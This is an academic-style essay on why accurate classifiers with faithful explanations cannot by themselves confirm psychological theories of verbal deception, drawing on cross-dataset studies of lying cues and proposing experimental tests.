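When learned cues match a theory, it is tempting to conclude that the theory is right. One theory of deception, for example, holds that liars distance themselves from what they say and therefore use "I" less often. Suppose a classifier is good at telling lies from true statements, and its pooled explanations show that it treats "I" as a sign of honesty. The argument for the theory would be:

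1. The classifier predicts well who is lying.
2. The explanations are faithful, so the classifier really does use "I".
3. The theory predicted this cue and its direction.
4. Therefore, people distance themselves from their lies.

The fourth statement can be false even if the first three are true. The labels may already contain the theory, for example because the people who labelled the texts had learned that liars avoid "I". BERTAgent's training texts, which came from agency dictionaries, had the same problem. The cue may also correlate with the label for a different reason from the one the theory gives. People who argue for an opinion they don't hold have fewer experiences of their own to mention, so they may write "I" less often without wanting to distance themselves. And if all the texts came from one website or experiment, the pattern may not exist anywhere else.

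How much a match supports a theory depends on how likely the match would be if the theory were false:

P(theory | match) = P(match | theory) × P(theory) / P(match)

As an invented example, suppose the theory has a 50% chance of being true and, if true, would produce the match 80% of the time. If the match would also occur 60% of the time when the theory is false, seeing it raises the theory's probability only to 57%. If it would occur just 10% of the time, the probability rises to 89%. A more accurate classifier doesn't add much support for the theory if a rival explanation predicts the same cue.

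### What accuracy and faithfulness leave open

Oh and Jin (2026) make a more general version of this argument in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*. Accuracy measures how well a model's predictions match outcomes, and faithfulness measures how well an explanation matches the model. Neither measures how well the model matches the workings of the phenomenon itself, so even perfect scores on both can't show that the model works the same way.

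Three cases illustrate this. In the first, neural networks detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Explanations highlighted, among other things, the markers that label the left or right side of the body. Swapping these markers between positive and negative images changed the output far more than swapping random patches did, so the explanations were right that the networks used the markers. But the markers predicted the diagnosis only because the positive and negative images came from different sources. The networks' performance fell by about half at new hospitals.

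In the second case, the misleading cue gives the right answer on every available image. Suppose sick patients always lie in a different position from healthy ones. A model that recognises the disease and one that recognises the position would then make the same predictions on all of those images, so no test on them could tell the models apart. An image of a sick patient in a healthy patient's position would distinguish them, but someone would have to obtain it deliberately, for instance by finding or setting up a ward where everyone is X-rayed in the same position.

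In the third case, two models give the right answer for every possible input, and there is no misleading cue. The models reach the answer by different steps, and only one works the way the phenomenon does. A scientist who explains that model will believe something true, but only by luck, because the other model would have passed the same checks.

Oh and Jin's objection applies to claims about causes and mechanisms, but they accept that an accurate model can justify trusting its predictions. The distancing theory claims that liars use "I" less and that they do so to distance themselves. Researchers can test the first claim without a classifier by counting "I" in true and false statements. The second claim is about cause, so it needs other evidence, however good the classifier is.

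Building the theory's categories into the classifier doesn't solve the problem, because its explanations will then feature those categories anyway.

### Claims about the model and claims about the world

Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, sort the possible mistakes into a matrix. This version adds the deception example:

| | Claim about the classifier | Claim about the world |
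|---|---|---|
| **The classifier's output depends on the cue** | Correct: "Removing 'I' pushes the output towards 'lie'" | Error: "So lying makes people avoid 'I'" |
| **The cue only correlates with the output** | Error: "The classifier uses 'I'" | Error: "'I' explains why the classifier is right about liars" |

A faithful explanation is enough only for the top left cell. Both cells about the world contain errors, so the matrix doesn't show what a justified claim about the world would look like. Elsewhere in the paper, Afroogh and colleagues write that attribution scores can at best suggest hypotheses. Stronger claims need causal evidence, as well as results that hold up in different settings.

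The two columns are easy to confuse. Afroogh and colleagues cite a study of a BERT classifier that assigned protocols for brain imaging. Integrated gradients highlighted words whose removal made the classifier perform much worse, but experts found that the highlights often missed the medically decisive concepts. The removal test suggests that the highlights were probably right about the classifier, and that its reasoning differed from the experts'. Afroogh and colleagues instead conclude that the highlights misrepresented the classifier's reasoning.

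### Explanations as a source of hypotheses

Both papers allow a more modest use. Oh and Jin distinguish between showing how a phenomenon actually works and suggesting how it might work. An explanation can suggest how a phenomenon might work if it fits existing theory, agrees with evidence from systems that scientists already understand, or leads to a test. On this view, a match with a well-supported theory is a good reason to investigate a cue further, but much of its credibility comes from the earlier evidence for the theory.

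Scientists do use explanations this way. Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rule of Thumb*, searched a database for articles that combined explanation methods with science and found 1,151. A language model read the abstracts and selected 111 that seemed to use explanations to form new hypotheses. The researchers checked these by hand and confirmed 56, or 4.9% of the 1,151. Thirty-nine of the 56 (70%) used SHAP.

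Rawal and colleagues call the 4.9% a lower bound, because the language model may have missed some articles. They say the true figure could be as high as 49% if the model missed relevant articles at the same rate as it wrongly selected irrelevant ones. There is no reason to expect those rates to be equal. Checking a sample of the 1,040 rejected articles would have given a better estimate. The 70% may be too high, since "SHAP" was one of the search terms and "LIME" was not. The search also named fields such as physics and medicine but not linguistics or psychology, so we can learn little from it about studies of language.

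An experiment in the same paper shows how such hypotheses can be wrong. Rawal and colleagues altered a diabetes dataset so that age was uncorrelated with the disease, then trained a model on it. SHAP and LIME still assigned age some importance, much as they do with suppressor features, so their explanations could suggest a false hypothesis about diabetes. The researchers' own method, which measures how much knowing a feature helps predict the model's output, assigned age almost no importance. But this method would still assign importance to a feature that merely occurs alongside the real cause.

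### Theories of verbal deception

Deception is a good test because psychologists have several theories about how lies differ from true statements:

| Theory | Reason for the difference | Predicted signs of a lie |
|---|---|---|
| Distancing | Liars want to avoid blame and discomfort | Less "I" and "my", more "they", more negation |
| Cognitive load | Inventing a consistent story takes effort | Shorter and simpler texts, fewer words like "but" and "except" |
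| Reality monitoring | Real memories contain what people saw, heard and felt | Fewer sensory details, places and times |

A fourth theory, the verifiability approach, predicts that liars avoid details that someone could check. As *The Deception Archive as a repository of standardized datasets* (Borgese, Loconte and colleagues, 2026) describes them, cognitive load, reality monitoring and the verifiability approach all give reasons to expect lies to differ from honest accounts in detail. A classifier that treats detail as a sign of honesty would therefore agree with all three without favouring any.

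A prediction can also depend on culture. Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger (2025), in *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?*, cite research in which liars from individualistic cultures used "I" less and liars from collectivistic cultures used it more. Researchers therefore need to decide in advance which direction of effect to predict for their own participants.

### Do the cues hold across datasets?

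Velutharambath and colleagues tested whether the predicted cues appear when a lie is defined by what the writer believes, a definition that separates deception from factual error. Under this definition, someone who thinks camels store water in their humps is lying when they argue that the humps contain fat, even though the claim is true.

The researchers collected three new datasets. For the first, people in Germany argued for a statement and then reported whether they believed it, which produced 1,031 texts. Because arguing for a statement can change what people believe, participants for the other two datasets, with 968 German and 804 English texts, first chose a statement they strongly believed and gave their reasons. They then wrote one argument for it and one for its opposite. The researchers promised a bonus for convincing arguments and told participants that the texts would appear in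 a public forum.

For comparison, the researchers used four existing English datasets. Two contain opinions on subjects such as abortion, one contains people's plans for the coming week, and one contains single sentences on any subject. The table shows how strongly some of the predicted cues correlated with honesty. The theories predict positive numbers throughout, and an asterisk marks results that were significant after correction for multiple tests:

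| Cue | New English arguments | Opinions (1,200 texts) | Opinions (2,500 texts) | Plans | Single sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| References to self | −0.03 | 0.17* | 0.15* | 0.09* | −0.04 |
| Number of words | −0.09 | 0.22* | 0.25* | 0.11* | −0.02 |
| Words like "but" and "except" | −0.02 | 0.11* | 0.10* | 0.02 | −0.01 |
| Words about space | 0.01 | 0.07 | −0.05 | −0.10* | 0.01 |

None of the more than 50 cues was significant in any of the three new datasets. A lack of data can't fully explain this. For references to self in the new English texts, the 95% interval runs from −0.10 to 0.04, which excludes the correlations in both opinion datasets.

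The classifiers showed the same contrast. When trained on the larger opinion dataset, they had an F1 of 0.71 to 0.77 on new topics. On the new datasets, their F1 was 0.41 to 0.55, where random guessing gives about 0.5.

The study measured the cues directly and didn't pool explanations, but it shows how the argument for distancing could fail. Explanations of a classifier for the larger opinion dataset would probably have shown that it treated "I" as a sign of honesty. The classifier would have been fairly accurate, the explanations could have been faithful, and the cue would have matched the theory. But the cue disappears when people argue about camels. The second opinion dataset would have seemed to confirm the finding, but researchers had collected it in a similar way.

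Velutharambath and colleagues suspect that earlier successes came mostly from peculiarities of the datasets. Their results fit this explanation but don't refute the theories. Little was at stake for the participants, and the researchers acknowledge that persuasive writing may hide signs of lying that other settings would reveal. Reality monitoring concerns memories of events, so persuasive arguments and statements about future plans hardly test it. The results do show that the claim "liars use 'I' less" is too broad and needs to specify what people are lying about and in what kind of text.

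Most deception research covers a narrow range of texts. In *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection*, Loconte, Festor and colleagues (2026) reviewed 289 reports and estimated an average accuracy of 74.4% on balanced data. About 82% of the reports used English data and 42% studied fake reviews. Only 12% used statements whose truth could be checked. Accuracy was 5.7 percentage points higher when researchers had told people to lie or tell the truth but couldn't check each statement, so high accuracy doesn't guarantee good labels.

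The same review cites some support for the theories that doesn't come from classifiers. People who coded statements by hand, using reality monitoring and a related method, reached about 70% accuracy. Single cues measured with word lists reached only about 55%, so even a real cue may help very little in judging any one statement.

### What would count as outside evidence?

**New data** is the easiest kind to get. Borgese and colleagues' Deception Archive contains 387,995 statements from 41 datasets in a common format, so a researcher who finds a cue in hotel reviews can check whether it also appears in interviews or personal stories. The archive also identifies writers where possible, which helps when splitting the data. It is less useful for comparing languages, since 95.5% of the statements are in English. More than half of the datasets also have labels that nobody can verify, so a cue could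 hold across many datasets because they share this weakness.

Experiments can separate a cue from its correlates by changing only the cue. For politeness, researchers could write pairs of requests that differ only in using "could you" or "can you", then show each judge one version at random. If "could you" gets higher ratings, the wording itself makes a request seem more polite, at least to those judges.

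For deception, the same experiment would add "I" to a statement and ask judges whether it sounds honest, which would show what people think liars do. Loconte and colleagues note that people are often no better than chance at spotting lies, so these judgments wouldn't show what liars actually do. To find that out, researchers have to control who lies. They could show everyone the same video, tell a random half to describe it falsely, and count the cues. Testing cognitive load would also require changing how hard it is to lie, for example by giving some liars time to prepare. If the theory is right, their lies should differ less from true statements.

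Preregistered predictions are most informative when rival explanations predict different results. Suppose people use "I" less when they give false opinions. If this is because they lack relevant experiences, the difference should shrink when liars can borrow details from something similar that happened to them. The difference should largely remain if they avoid "I" to distance themselves. When researchers record both predictions before collecting the data, either result can help them choose between the explanations.
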